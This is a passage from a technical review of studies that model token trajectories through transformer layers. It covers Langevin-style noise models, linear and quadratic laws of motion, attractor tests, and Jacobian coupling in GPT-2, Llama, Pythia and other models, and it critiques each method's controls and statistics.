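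Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 70% of the points to tell true positions from predicted ones, then tested it on the rest. Across 14 combinations of starting and target layer between 12 and 21, its accuracy ranged from 46% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The true and predicted positions are therefore very hard to separate with a flat boundary.

This does not show that the predictions are accurate for individual tokens. The classifier receives two sets of points without information about which prediction belongs to which token, so shuffling the predictions among the tokens would not change its task. Suppose a cloud has four tokens, at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the next layer swaps the first two. The cloud has not changed, so the rule predicts no movement. The predicted cloud matches the true one, but the predictions for the two swapped tokens are each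 wrong by 4 units, the full width of the cloud.

The agreement is also partly built in. Put the hidden states at layer l into a matrix with one column per token. Its singular value decomposition is R(l) D(l) V(l)ᵀ, where D(l) holds the singular values and V(l) records how much of each direction each token has. For layer m, the rule gives

predicted: R(m) D(m) V(l)ᵀ  true: R(m) D(m) V(m)ᵀ.

The predicted and true clouds differ only in V, which contains the information about individual tokens. R(m) and D(m), which determine how far the cloud extends in every direction, are computed from the true positions at layer m. The predicted cloud therefore extends exactly as far as the true one in every direction, even if every token is in the wrong place, so comparing the two clouds tests only the finer details of their shape.

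Sarfati and colleagues also used the Langevin equation to simulate ten paths from each token's position at layer 12, and compared the resulting clouds with the true ones up to layer 16. The simulated and true clouds matched closely along the first four main directions, but this comparison is also between clouds, not individual tokens' paths.

The variance of the noise may be the most informative result about individual tokens. It depends on the target layer but not on the starting layer, so predicting layer 20 from layer 19 leaves about as much variance unexplained as predicting it from layer 10. This is odd, because a hidden state changes much less over one layer than over ten. It also conflicts with the Langevin equation, in which noise accumulates from layer to layer. For predictions one layer ahead in GPT-2, the equation gives only about a sixth of the noise variance that Sarfati and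 colleagues measured.

One explanation is that the rule predicts little about individual tokens in most directions. If the predicted and true positions had the same mean and variance but were otherwise unrelated, the variance of their difference would be twice the variance at the target layer, whatever the starting layer. The way the rule matches directions could cause this. Main directions with nearly equal singular values can mix or swap order between layers, and their signs are arbitrary, so the rule may assign a token's coordinate to the wrong direction. Fitting the rule to the tokens themselves and testing it on held-out tokens would avoid this problem.

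The noise is also large. At layer 24 of GPT-2, if 0.64 is the logarithm, the fitted variance is about 143 per coordinate and a typical noise vector has a length of about 380. If 0.64 is the factor itself, the length is about 220. The plot of the tokens' positions along the first main direction, which lies near the average hidden state, ends at 400. The variation that the rule leaves unexplained is therefore of the same order of magnitude as the part of the hidden state that the tokens share.

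The noise must also be stronger in some directions than in others, although the equation assumes it is equally strong in all of them. Along each main direction, the predicted and true coordinates have the same mean square, so the mean square of their difference is at most four times that value. The singular values fall by several orders of magnitude from the first directions to the last, so the noise must fall too. Each coordinate of the hidden state mixes many main directions, which would explain why the coordinates' variances look alike.

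### Random text and random weights

To test how much of the common path depends on language, Sarfati and colleagues fed GPT-2 sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The trajectories clustered around a path similar to that of real text, but a linear classifier could separate the two groups at every layer. The paper describes the two paths as distinct but adjacent. They need not be far apart to be separable, because in 1,024 dimensions a small but consistent offset can be enough. Much of the path thus seems to come from the network regardless of the text, while a smaller part depends on whether the text is language.

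For the second, they used random weights. An untrained GPT-2 gives straight, nearly parallel trajectories to which the noise model does not apply. The residuals had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and their variance did not depend on the target layer alone. But they were much smaller than in the trained model, so the noise model fails because of the form of the noise, not because the untrained network is less predictable. The untrained network's hidden states probably also have much smaller norms, so a fair comparison would divide the noise by the spread of the tokens in each network.

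They also reset only layers 13 to 24 and kept the first 12 as trained. The trajectories followed their usual course up to layer 12 and then stopped, apart from a slight diffusion around the point they had reached. Tokens do move in the fully untrained model, probably because their hidden states are much shorter. GPT-2 normalises a hidden state before each part of a layer processes it, so a layer with random weights adds a vector of roughly the same small length however long the hidden state is. This visibly moves the short starting vectors of an untrained network but barely changes the longer hidden states that come out of 12 trained layers.

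If anything, tokens stay closer together in the untrained network than in the trained one, so closeness of paths alone is not evidence of learned computation. In the trained GPT-2, unlike the untrained network, the common path is long and curved, and the differences between tokens grow along it.

### The same form in other models

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the analysis on the *Walden* pieces with four other open models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the rotation, stretching and exponentially growing Gaussian noise all recurred, but with different parameters. The noise variance grows by about 31% per layer (λ ≈ 0.27), compared with 20% in GPT-2. From the first layer to the last, the variance grows more than 4,000-fold in Llama 2 and about 60-fold in GPT-2, so the number of layers alone does not explain the difference.

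The cloud itself stretches after every layer, so these figures are not the rate at which tokens become less predictable with depth. If the noise grew in proportion to the cloud, the relative error would stay the same. Differences in λ between models therefore partly reflect how fast their hidden states grow.

Mistral 7B, which has the same number of layers and width as Llama 2, followed the pattern up to layer 31, but at layer 32 the predictions were much worse than the trend implied. The 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, with 16 and 28 layers, also departed from the pattern at their last layer. The first few layers also deviated in all the models.

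Sarfati and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might be responsible, since it could disturb the first and last layers most. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version would test this. Another possibility is that the last layer serves a different purpose, because only the output head uses its result. Whatever the cause, researchers should examine the last step separately, particularly because it determines the prediction.

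The pattern recurs in five models, so it is probably not peculiar to GPT-2, although all five have 7 billion parameters or fewer and the main text was a single nineteenth-century book. Some of the recurrence is guaranteed, because the rule reproduces the extent of any cloud it is applied to. The exponential growth and Gaussian shape of the noise are better evidence, because the untrained GPT-2 had neither. *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, a conference talk by Liu, Sarfati and colleagues, extends the work to further models and reports that they progress through distinct learning stages, but the abstract gives no measurements.

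### Continuity and growing steps in Llama 3.1

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. They used the last token of each of 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The passages ranged from 100 to 500 characters, unlike the pieces of *Walden*, which were all the same length. For each token, they recorded the hidden state twice per layer, before the attention part and before the feed-forward part, which gives 64 points per trajectory.

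For each coordinate of the hidden state, or "unit", Fernando and Guitchounts computed the correlation across passages between its values at one point and the next. The correlation was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Units also tended to keep their sign. Fernando and Guitchounts find this surprising because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, but a high correlation is likely regardless of what the layers do, as is a high cosine between consecutive hidden states. Even if a layer adds something uncorrelated with the unit, with a standard deviation across passages three quarters as large as the unit's, the correlation is still 0.8. The result shows that tokens largely keep their positions relative to one another from one point to the next, but not that they move in the same direction.

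Step length was fairly constant in the early layers, then increased, most steeply in the last third of the model. The feed-forward parts produced longer steps than the attention parts. As the steps lengthened, successive hidden states became more similar in direction. This can happen if the hidden state grows faster than the steps, because a longer vector needs a longer addition to turn by the same angle.

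Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from point to point. The curves circled 10.74 times on average, but hardly at all after they shuffled the order of the layers, and they liken the pattern to unstable periodic orbits. A random walk is a better control. When a quantity is plotted against its own slope, the curve moves right while the slope is positive and left while it is negative, so any fluctuation traces loops. A random walk of 64 points with independent Gaussian steps circles about 11 times on average when the slope is taken from the two neighbouring points, so the reported count is not evidence of periodic computation.

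Fernando and Guitchounts plotted the average trajectory in two dimensions, and it curves through the early layers. They made one plot with principal component analysis and another with an autoencoder, a network they trained to compress each hidden state into two numbers and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder is nonlinear and could bend a straight path, so its plot is weak evidence of curvature. Principal component analysis is linear and projects straight lines to straight lines, so the path must also curve in the full space, although a random walk would produce a curve too. The individual trajectories lie around the average, as they do in GPT-2.

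### Do displaced tokens return to the path?

A common path would mean more if the network actively kept tokens on it. In the theory of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or path that nearby trajectories approach over time. Fernando and Guitchounts tested for something similar by moving a hidden state off its trajectory and following what happened next:

1. They took the plane of the first two principal components, computed from all passages and all layers together, and laid a grid of typically 10 by 10 points over it.
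2. They ran the model on a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."
3. At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden state with one of the grid points, converted back into 4,096 numbers.
4. They followed the displaced state through the next 12 half-layer steps and drew its movement in the plane as an arrow.

The preprint and the later conference version of *Transformer Dynamics* describe the outcome differently, and layer 7 is the only layer at which both report a recovery. In the preprint's main text, states displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best. Those displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from the undisturbed trajectory, and those displaced at layer 31 did even worse. The preprint's abstract, however, places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. In the conference version, states displaced at layers 0 and 7 moved back towards their original position,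 while those displaced at later layers moved systematically but not back towards it. The conference version describes this result as preliminary.

In the experiment, how a displaced state moves depends on the layer and on where in the plane the state starts. This rules out the simplest account of the common path, in which each layer adds the same vector to every state. If that were so, each displaced state would move parallel to the undisturbed one and stay at a constant distance from it.

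It does not establish an attractor. A grid point fixes only two coordinates, so converting it back to a hidden state sets the other 4,094 directions to an average over all layers and passages. This removes nearly everything specific to the prompt and gives every grid point the same content in those directions. The arrows may point the same way because the network responds to this shared content, not because it corrects the displacement. A simple control would be to place the state at its true position in the plane, with the other directions still replaced by the average. If even this state left the undisturbed trajectory, the displacement could not be the reason.

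States that converge in a plane may also diverge in the remaining directions. If the experiment left the other token positions untouched, attention would keep adding information from the intact text to the displaced state, and this alone could move the state back towards its old course. A single prompt cannot show how general the effect is. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model reacts to subtler changes, and they propose adding noise or exchanging hidden states between texts.

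The tokens of *Walden* also give reason to doubt that there is an attractor. In GPT-2, the cloud of tokens stretches further after each layer, so the absolute differences between natural texts grow, whereas an attractor common to all of them would shrink those differences. An attractor might still exist around each token's own trajectory, or in Llama 3.1 but not in GPT-2. The Jacobian of a layer would be a more direct test, since it gives the effect of a small displacement in all 4,096 directions and leaves the rest of the hidden state intact.

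## Fitting one law of motion to all tokens

Sarfati and colleagues' equation reproduces the cloud of tokens at each layer, but an individual token can end up far from its predicted position. It is harder to find one rule per layer that predicts each token's step from its current hidden state alone. The usual test is to fit the rule to some tokens and check its predictions on others.

### Linear shortcuts between layers

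The simplest such rule is multiplication by a matrix. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix for every pair of layers in the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and in BERT, a 24-layer model that fills in masked words. They passed 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through each model, recorded the hidden states at one random position per sentence, and used linear regression to find the matrix A that minimises the sum of

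‖A x(l) − x(m)‖²

over all sentences, where l is the earlier layer and m the later one. On 3,000 other sentences, A x(l) was consistently a better approximation of the later state than the unchanged state x(l).

The matrices also helped to predict the model's output. Yom Din and colleagues mapped hidden states from each layer directly to the last one, applied the output head and checked whether the top-ranked token matched the full model's. For the early layers of GPT-2, it matched in 28% to 45% of cases. Before the first layer, GPT-2's hidden state contains only the current token and its position, so a matrix applied there can at best learn which word usually comes next. A match in the early layers therefore doesn't show that the model has already processed the context.

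In a 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues also replaced the attention parts with matrices that act on each position separately, so that no information could pass between positions from then on. This did less damage than replacing the feed-forward parts or the normalisation. They suggest that tokens often take in most of their context in the early layers. If so, a rule that ignores context should work better later in the network.

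Engineers already use linear shortcuts to shrink models. *ReplaceMe* (2025) removes a run of consecutive layers and fits a single matrix in their place, according to *From Layers to Submodules* (2026). But errors can build up over successive replacements. In the experiments of *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), replacing only the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.71. Replacing five layers in succession raised it by 151. Each replacement produces slightly wrong hidden states, which the next linear map fits less well. A fitted law may therefore hold only for the hidden states that the intact model produces.

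### How the residual connection makes layers look linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a matrix can turn the hidden states at one layer into those at the next. They put the two sets of states into matrices X and Y, subtracted the mean from each, and divided each by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their score is

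linearity = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²,

the share of the later states' variance that the best matrix reproduces. It was close to 1, typically about 0.99, in all the text-generating models they tested, including versions of GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM.

Most of this happens because each layer adds its output to the existing state. Suppose a layer adds a random vector to each token, unrelated to its hidden state, and the standard deviation of these vectors is a tenth of that of the states. If the variance of the states was 1, it is now 1.01, and the identity matrix accounts for 1 of that 1.01. The linearity score is therefore 1/1.01, or about 0.99, even though the added vectors can't be predicted from the hidden states.

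Razzhigaev and colleagues found that real layers add vectors that are short compared with the hidden state. When they scored these steps instead of the states, linearity fell considerably, so a law of motion has to be judged by how well it predicts steps. The linearity score for the states also declined during pretraining in every model for which they had intermediate versions, so models don't acquire near-linearity through training.

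### From individual tokens to averaged paths

Quemy uses each rule to predict steps and scores it by the share of the variance in steps it explains. The common translation does not count towards this score, because a movement that is the same for every token adds nothing to the variance.

He cut 25,000 Wikipedia articles to 128 tokens each and passed them through Pythia-160M. For each vocabulary entry (such as "dog") that occurred at least five times, he averaged the states just before its occurrences, which gave him 25,268 trajectories.

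A law that describes the averages well may be wrong for individual states. If every individual state followed the same affine map, the averages would follow it too, but this is not generally true of nonlinear laws. Suppose a coordinate's step equals the square of its value, and "dog" occurs only twice, with the coordinate starting at 1 in one occurrence and 3 in the other. The steps are 1 and 9, so the average starting value is 2 and the average step is 5, but the law gives a step of 4 for a state at 2.

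Averages of few occurrences are also unreliable. Quemy randomly split each token's occurrences into two halves and compared their averages at the last layer. The noise measured this way was 40% of the typical distance between different tokens for tokens seen five times, and 2% for tokens seen more than a thousand times.

He fitted three kinds of rule for each layer, using 80% of the vocabulary entries, and tested them on the remaining 20%:

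- The affine map multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a fixed vector.
- The quadratic map also uses all products of two coordinates. For a state of 16 numbers, it has 153 coefficients per predicted number instead of 17.
- The Kramers–Moyal estimator, a standard tool for noisy physical systems, finds the 64 training tokens closest to the current state and predicts their average step. It assumes no particular formula but needs close neighbours.

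Close neighbours are rare in 768 dimensions, so Quemy first projected the states onto a few principal components, the same ones at every layer. He reports most results for 16 components and says Yom Din and colleagues worked at that width, although they fitted full-width matrices. Once each layer is centred and rescaled to the same size, the 16 components keep 83% of the variance of all layers together, but only 12% at layer 0 and 52% at the output.

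### Is the law curved?

The quadratic map predicted the steps of held-out tokens better than the affine map at all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. It was also better at all 24 layers of Pythia-410M, except when Quemy kept 64 components. The table gives the median share of step variance explained.

| Components kept | Pythia-160M, affine | Pythia-160M, quadratic | Pythia-410M, affine | Pythia-410M, quadratic |
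|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A lack of data probably explains the exception. With 64 components, the quadratic map has 2,145 coefficients per predicted number, and Quemy had only 9,549 training trajectories for Pythia-410M. When he cut the Pythia-160M data to the same number of trajectories, the quadratic map also did poorly on that model, winning at only 4 of 12 layers. The Kramers–Moyal estimator beat the affine map at 11 of 12 layers with 16 components but at only one with 64, because a token's 64 nearest neighbors are not very close when there are that many components.

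However, a nonlinear rule in 16 dimensions doesn't mean that the layer itself acts nonlinearly. For example, if hidden states have two coordinates and all lie on the parabola y = x², a layer that moves each token by y in the x direction follows a law that is linear in x and y. But someone who records only x will see steps of size x², which a quadratic rule fits perfectly. If the hidden states were Gaussian instead, the best guess of y from x would be a straight line, and the rule would look affine.

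Quemy checked for this with artificial data. He fitted an affine map at full width, applied it to the real states, and added the map's error on another token chosen at random. The resulting data follow an affine law by construction, yet in 16 dimensions the quadratic map did better than the affine one at all 12 layers, by 88% of its original margin. When he replaced the real states with samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, the quadratic map did better at none. Most of the apparent curvature therefore comes from how the real states are distributed.

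In all 768 dimensions, an affine map explained between 57% and 91% of the variance in the average trajectories' steps, depending on the layer. A neural network that could learn any curved rule added only 1 to 3 percentage points. Quemy also added a known nonlinear term to the data, and the network recovered about half of it. After correcting for this, he estimates that 3.4% of the step is non-affine. For 64,000 individual states, the non-affine share ranged from 2% to 25% across layers, with a median of 17%. Averaging over contexts thus removes most of the nonlinearity.

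A rule without context also misses much of the variation in individual states. At the layer where the affine map did worst, it explained 45% of the variance in steps. The network added at most 15 points at any layer, so at least about 40% of the variance remained unexplained at the affine map's worst layer. Some of this may be nonlinearity that the network failed to learn, but the influence of the other words is a likely source of the rest.

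Quemy does not know whether attention or the feed-forward parts cause the nonlinearity. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, provides some evidence about the feed-forward parts of the same model, Pythia-160M. Replacing just one of them with its best affine approximation raised perplexity by 9% to 118%, depending on the layer. The same replacement in GPT-2 Large never raised it by more than 3.7%, so the law is probably closer to linear in some model families than in others.

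Balogh also examined whether the nonlinearity matters more for some tokens than others. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, he identified 221 tokens for which the affine replacement hurt performance on average. Of the 149 that occurred often enough to test in a second set of Wikipedia articles, only 47 showed the same effect. A law that ignores the token's identity therefore seems to lose little accuracy. Context was not a good predictor either, since a classifier given the whole input to the feed-forward part did only slightly better than chance at identifying the cases where the replacement hurt performance.

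### Tokens do not drift towards crowded regions

In many physical systems, particles drift towards places where there are already many of them, while random motion spreads them out again. The drift is then

a(x) = D ∇log p(x),

where p is the density of particles, ∇log p points in the direction in which the logarithm of the density rises fastest, and D is a matrix describing the noise. If tokens obeyed this equation, each layer would push them into denser regions, which could explain why their paths stay together.

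Quemy found no sign of this. The equation requires the drift to make an angle of less than 90° with the direction of rising density, whatever the noise. In simulated clouds that followed the equation, every point met this condition. In Pythia-160M, 48% of tokens met it, compared with 49% when he paired each step with the density gradient of a different token. The result was similar after he subtracted the common translation, so the translation is unlikely to be hiding a tendency to move towards crowded regions.

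The tokens could still be moving downhill on some other landscape. Downhill drift cannot carry a token in a circle, because the token would have to return to its starting height. The drift (−y, x), for example, carries tokens around the origin, so no landscape can produce it. Quemy fitted the best landscape he could at each layer and compared it with the unrestricted quadratic map. The landscape accounted for 55% to 96% of what the quadratic map explained, and he attributes the rest to rotation.

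The smaller of these values may not be meaningful, because a law that does not rotate at full width still appeared to rotate by 1% to 23% in 16 dimensions. The larger values exceed this range, and Quemy traces them to the affine part of the law. The rotation in Sarfati and colleagues' equation came from the whole cloud turning, whereas Quemy's comes from a rule he tested on the steps of held-out tokens.

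### Most of the step is common to all tokens

According to Quemy, the common translation makes up a median of 76% of the squared length of the steps. He does not say whether he measured this on the full hidden states or on a projection. He probably used a projection onto 16 components, because the accompanying calibration value matches the one for 16 components. With a share of 76%, the cosine formula for a common translation gives a cosine similarity of about 0.76 between the steps of two otherwise unrelated tokens.

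The share is probably lower for individual tokens, because averaging removes much of the context-specific movement. For example, if context added a movement as long as the common translation and at right angles to the rest, the common share would fall from 76% to 43%. Quemy also reports no value for an untrained network, so we can't conclude from the high share that the model has learned to move its tokens together.

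In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) fitted a separate linear map to the 64 nearest neighbours of each hidden state in seven small models, two of which have no attention. The predicted and actual steps pointed in almost the same direction. But if the common translation accounts for 76% of the squared step length, predicting the mean step for every token already gives a cosine similarity of about 0.87. Yoo did not subtract the mean step, so it is unclear how much the maps capture beyond it.

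Yoo also tested how much the part of the step that the maps miss affects the model's output. He replaced a layer's output with the map's prediction and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Tokens with larger prediction errors tended to show larger changes, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in the four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2. Yoo concludes that the computation that matters for the model's output is concentrated in the part his maps miss. However, a larger disturbance in any direction would usually change the output more, so to support his conclusion he would need to compare the errors with random disturbances of the same length.

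### Differences between tokens persist

Quemy also tested whether his law can generate whole trajectories. He started each held-out token at its real layer-0 state and applied the fitted law 12 times, each time adding random noise of the size and shape he had measured. The simulated tokens were too close together. Midway through the network, their spread was 53% of the real tokens' spread. This ratio rose to 87% just before the last transition, which includes the model's final normalisation, and fell to about 25% after it.

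He then replaced the random noise with the rule's actual prediction errors, giving each simulated token the errors from one real token in their original order. The simulated tokens' spread was now between 93% and 119% of the real tokens' spread at every layer except the last, where it was 47%.

Errors in a consistent direction add up, while independent errors partly cancel out. Without drift, 12 independent pushes of length one carry a token about 3.5 units on average, but 12 pushes in the same direction carry it 12 units. The rule's errors on one token must therefore be related from layer to layer. Sarfati and colleagues' equation leaves this out because its successive pushes are independent.

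This shows that tokens differ in lasting ways that the 16-number state does not capture. Quemy describes the missing part as the token's identity, but the other 752 dimensions of the hidden state may carry it, in which case a law fitted to the full hidden state could predict it. Some of it may also be sampling noise. A token seen five times appears in the same five contexts at every layer, so the peculiarities of those contexts would look like a lasting property of the token.

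Tokens also keep much of their relative position in the cloud. Quemy ranked them by the cosine similarity between their hidden state and the average direction of all tokens, and the ranks at the first and last layers had a correlation of 0.76. He also calculated how much of the variation in relative standing came from differences between tokens rather than from changes in the same token across layers. For the cosine similarity, differences between tokens accounted for 75% of the variation on Wikipedia text, 67% on the Pile (a more varied collection) and 77% in Pythia-410M. For local density, measured by the distance to the tenth-nearest token, they accounted for 79% to 87%.

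Other properties were less stable. In Pythia-160M, the rank correlation between the first and last layers was −0.17 for vector length and −0.59 for how evenly that length is spread across the vector's coordinates. In Pythia-410M, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.59.

Word frequency might explain part of the stability. At every layer, the average of a few occurrences tends to lie further from the centre of the cloud than the average of many. Rare tokens would therefore stay far from the centre even if nothing else about them persisted. Comparing only tokens of similar frequency would show how much stability remains, and using an untrained model as a control would show how much of the remainder comes from the residual connection.

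### Does every topic have its own law?

Kayal and Dashti fitted matrices to individual school and university subjects, and their results seem to contradict the idea of a single law. In all seven Qwen and Llama models they tested, a fit to half of a subject's questions was nearly always enough to recognise the subject.

The matrices differ between subjects partly according to the subjects' meaning. For a third of subjects, the subject with the most similar matrix also had the most similar name, as measured by a separate language model, compared with 2% by chance. But college computer science, econometrics and computer security all had machine learning among their closest neighbours. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may apply the same quantitative reasoning to all of them.

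These results show that the matrices differ reliably between subjects, but not how large the differences are. Even a very small difference can identify a subject if it is consistent. Kayal and Dashti report which subjects are closest, but not the distances between subjects or how well one subject's matrix predicts another's trajectories.

Even a single law would produce different matrices for different subjects, because the method builds the directions it compares from each subject's own hidden states. Suppose every layer lengthens every vector by 10%. If one subject's states vary only in the first and second coordinates, and another's only in the second and third, the fitted directions span two different planes even though the law is the same. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that each subject's average hidden state might reveal the same groupings. A nonlinear law would add further differences,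 since its best linear approximation changes from region to region.

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) approximates GPT-2 Large with a linear system of only 32 dimensions. The system reproduces almost perfectly how strongly the final output reacts to a vector added at each layer, and the agreement improves with model size across the GPT-2 family. But the approximation applies within a given context, so the result is compatible both with one nonlinear law for all contexts and with a different law for each context.

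A more direct test is to fit the law on one kind of text and use it on another. Yom Din and colleagues did this with Wikipedia and news sentences, using linear maps from each layer to the last. After the swap, BERT's maps predicted the model's top choice about as often as before, while the 24-layer GPT-2's maps did so 5.5% to 8% less often. Most of what a linear rule can predict therefore carries over between these two kinds of text, although both are edited English prose and more alike than, say, legal writing and algebra.

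## Linearised layers: whether blocks act alike on different tokens

A trajectory records how a layer moved one hidden state, but not how it would have moved a slightly different one. Suppose a token in a model with two-dimensional hidden states moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The layer could be adding (1, 0) to every state or doubling every state, since both would produce this step. If the token had started at (1, 0.1), adding would have moved it to (2, 0.1) and doubling would have moved it to (2, 0.2).

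The Jacobian captures this difference. It is the matrix J for which

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J δ

holds for any small change δ, where f(x) is the vector that the layer adds to the hidden state x. J is zero for the layer that adds (1, 0) to everything, and it is the identity matrix for the layer that doubles everything. The common translation therefore drops out of the Jacobian and can't make two tokens look alike, as it does when one compares their steps. Jacobians also allow a direct test of sense (b), the shared law of motion. If every token at a layer followed the same affine map, the Jacobian would be the same for every token.

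### How the coupling score works

The method comes from research on image recognition. Li and Papyan (2023), in *Residual Alignment*, studied ResNets, image classifiers that add the output of each block of layers to a running vector, as transformers do. They found that the Jacobians of different blocks had similar strongest input and output directions. The alignment was absent before training. It was also absent in networks without skip connections, which carry the running vector past each block unchanged. Aubry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models, where a block is simply a layer and one can compare tokens as well as layers. Their measure, which they call coupling, takes five steps:

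1. Compute the Jacobian J of the vector that a layer adds at one token position with respect to the hidden state at the same or an earlier position. Leave out the skip connection, which would add the identity matrix to every token's own Jacobian and make them all look more alike.
2. Decompose J into U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the corresponding output directions, and the singular values in S give the strength of the response.
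3. Take a second Jacobian J′ from another layer or token and keep its K strongest input and output directions, V′ and U′.
4. Compute A = U′ᵀ J V′. If J and J′ have the same directions in the same order, A is diagonal and contains J's own K largest singular values.
5. Compute the score c = 1 − ‖A − S_K‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K), where s₁ to s_K are those singular values and S_K is the diagonal matrix that contains them.

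For example, let J multiply the first coordinate by 3 and leave the second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The table compares J with three other matrices, written row by row.

| J′ | A | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (0, 0.5): same directions | (3, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1.25, 0.75), (0.75, 1.25): directions turned by 45° | (2, −1), (−1, 2) | 0.5 |
| (−2, 0), (0, −0.5): same axes, opposite response | (−3, 0), (0, −1) | −0.58 |

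The first pair gets the full score even though J responds more strongly than J′. Two coupled layers can therefore have different laws of motion, as long as they map the same input directions to the same output directions.

Unrelated directions can score well above zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions they make A almost zero, which leaves a score of about 1 − √(s₁² + … + s_K²) / (s₁ + … + s_K). If the K singular values are equal, this is 1 − 1/√K, or 0.68 for K = 10. It approaches zero only if one singular value is much larger than the rest. Two models with the same alignment can therefore score differently if the singular values are more even in one than in the other.

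### Coupling across tokens and layers

Aubry and colleagues examined more than 30 language models, from GPT-2 to Llama models with 70 billion parameters. In one test, they compared the last token's Jacobians at layers 9 to 16 for the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is". In the trained models, the matrices A had a visible diagonal and small values elsewhere. In untrained versions, this pattern appeared only when they compared a Jacobian with itself, which guarantees it. This evidence comes from the matrices themselves, so it doesn't depend on the score's baseline.

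They also found that the Jacobians describing a token's effect on its own next state were strongly coupled across tokens. For one token's effect on another, which passes through attention, the coupling varied in strength between pairs. However, the plots show absolute values, so they can't distinguish a shared response from an opposite one, as in the last row of the table.

Untrained models generally showed no coupling between tokens for randomly chosen layers. This is expected if the two layers are different, because their random weights are unrelated. A stricter control would compare tokens at the same layer of an untrained model, where the shared weights guarantee some agreement. For instance, a feed-forward part without its nonlinear function would have the same Jacobian for every input, trained or not. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of the similarity between tokens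 at one layer is learned. The coupling between layers is better evidence of an effect of training, because layers have separate weights.

In the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, this coupling between layers started low and rose throughout training. It also became more local, with neighbouring layers more strongly coupled than distant ones. Among fully trained models, a layer's coupling with the other layers peaked in the middle of the Llama models, but in the Gemma models it was high in the early layers and declined steadily with depth. Adding "Let's think step by step" to mathematics questions changed these patterns only slightly.

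### Coupling and benchmark scores

For each model, Aubry and colleagues averaged the coupling over all pairs of layers and compared it with the model's average score on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks. Coupling accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.8) and was more closely related to them than parameter count, number of layers or width. They suggest that simpler trajectories may help a model generalise to new inputs.

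The models aren't independent, since many belong to the same family or are fine-tuned from the same base model. Differences in training are probably a larger confound. Pythia 12B was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and scores 38.8 on the leaderboard, while the much smaller Phi-2 was trained on 1.4 trillion and scores 61.3. Coupling grows during training, so longer or better training could raise both coupling and benchmark scores without one causing the other.

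The formula may also contribute to the link between coupling and benchmark scores. For the main comparison, Aubry and colleagues set K to a tenth of the model's width, which gives 77 directions for the narrowest model and 819 for the widest. If all directions were equally strong but unrelated, the narrowest model would score 0.89 and the widest 0.97. Wider models also tend to do better on benchmarks. This can't be the whole explanation, because width alone predicted benchmark scores less well than coupling did, but subtracting each model's score for unrelated directions would make the comparison fairer.

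Aubry and colleagues also trained three 24-layer vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens, on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. The networks differed in how often training randomly skipped a layer. Coupling on the training images accounted for 93% of the variance in test accuracy. But the data points are successive checkpoints from only three runs, and anything that rises steadily during training would also correlate with accuracy. Comparing many finished networks trained on the same data would be more informative.

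### How straight the paths are

Aubry and colleagues measured the line-shape score on 1,200 prompts and found a mean of 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. A straight path scores 1. The benchmark for perpendicular steps, √L, averages about 5.8 across the models they list, which have between 12 and 80 layers. The untrained paths are therefore slightly less straight than paths with perpendicular steps, and the trained paths are somewhat straighter.

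How small the difference is becomes clearer from the average cosine between two steps of the same path. If every step has length one, the squared distance from start to end is

L + L(L − 1) × average cosine.

In a 32-layer model, a score of 4.25 means that the 32 unit steps carry the token 7.5 units from its starting point. Perpendicular steps would carry it 5.7 units, and a straight path would carry it 32. The average cosine between pairs of steps is 0.025. The trained paths have a preferred direction, but each step is mostly perpendicular to most of the others. ResNets score between 2 and 3, but their paths have different numbers of steps, so they aren't necessarily straighter relative to the perpendicular case.

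The untrained score seems to contradict Sarfati and colleagues, who found straight trajectories in an untrained GPT-2. Their choice of axes probably explains the difference, because the first axis lies close to the average final state. If a path consists of equally long steps perpendicular to one another, each step has the same component in the direction of the endpoint. The token then seems to advance steadily in a straight line along that direction, and the plot doesn't show the rest of its movement.

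Aubry and colleagues propose that coupling makes paths straighter and hidden states grow exponentially. They approximate each step by J x(l) and assume that all layers have the same directions and strengths, and that each input direction matches its output direction. Every layer then multiplies the hidden state's component along the i-th direction by 1 + sᵢ, so the components grow exponentially. A state that lies along a single direction moves in a straight line.

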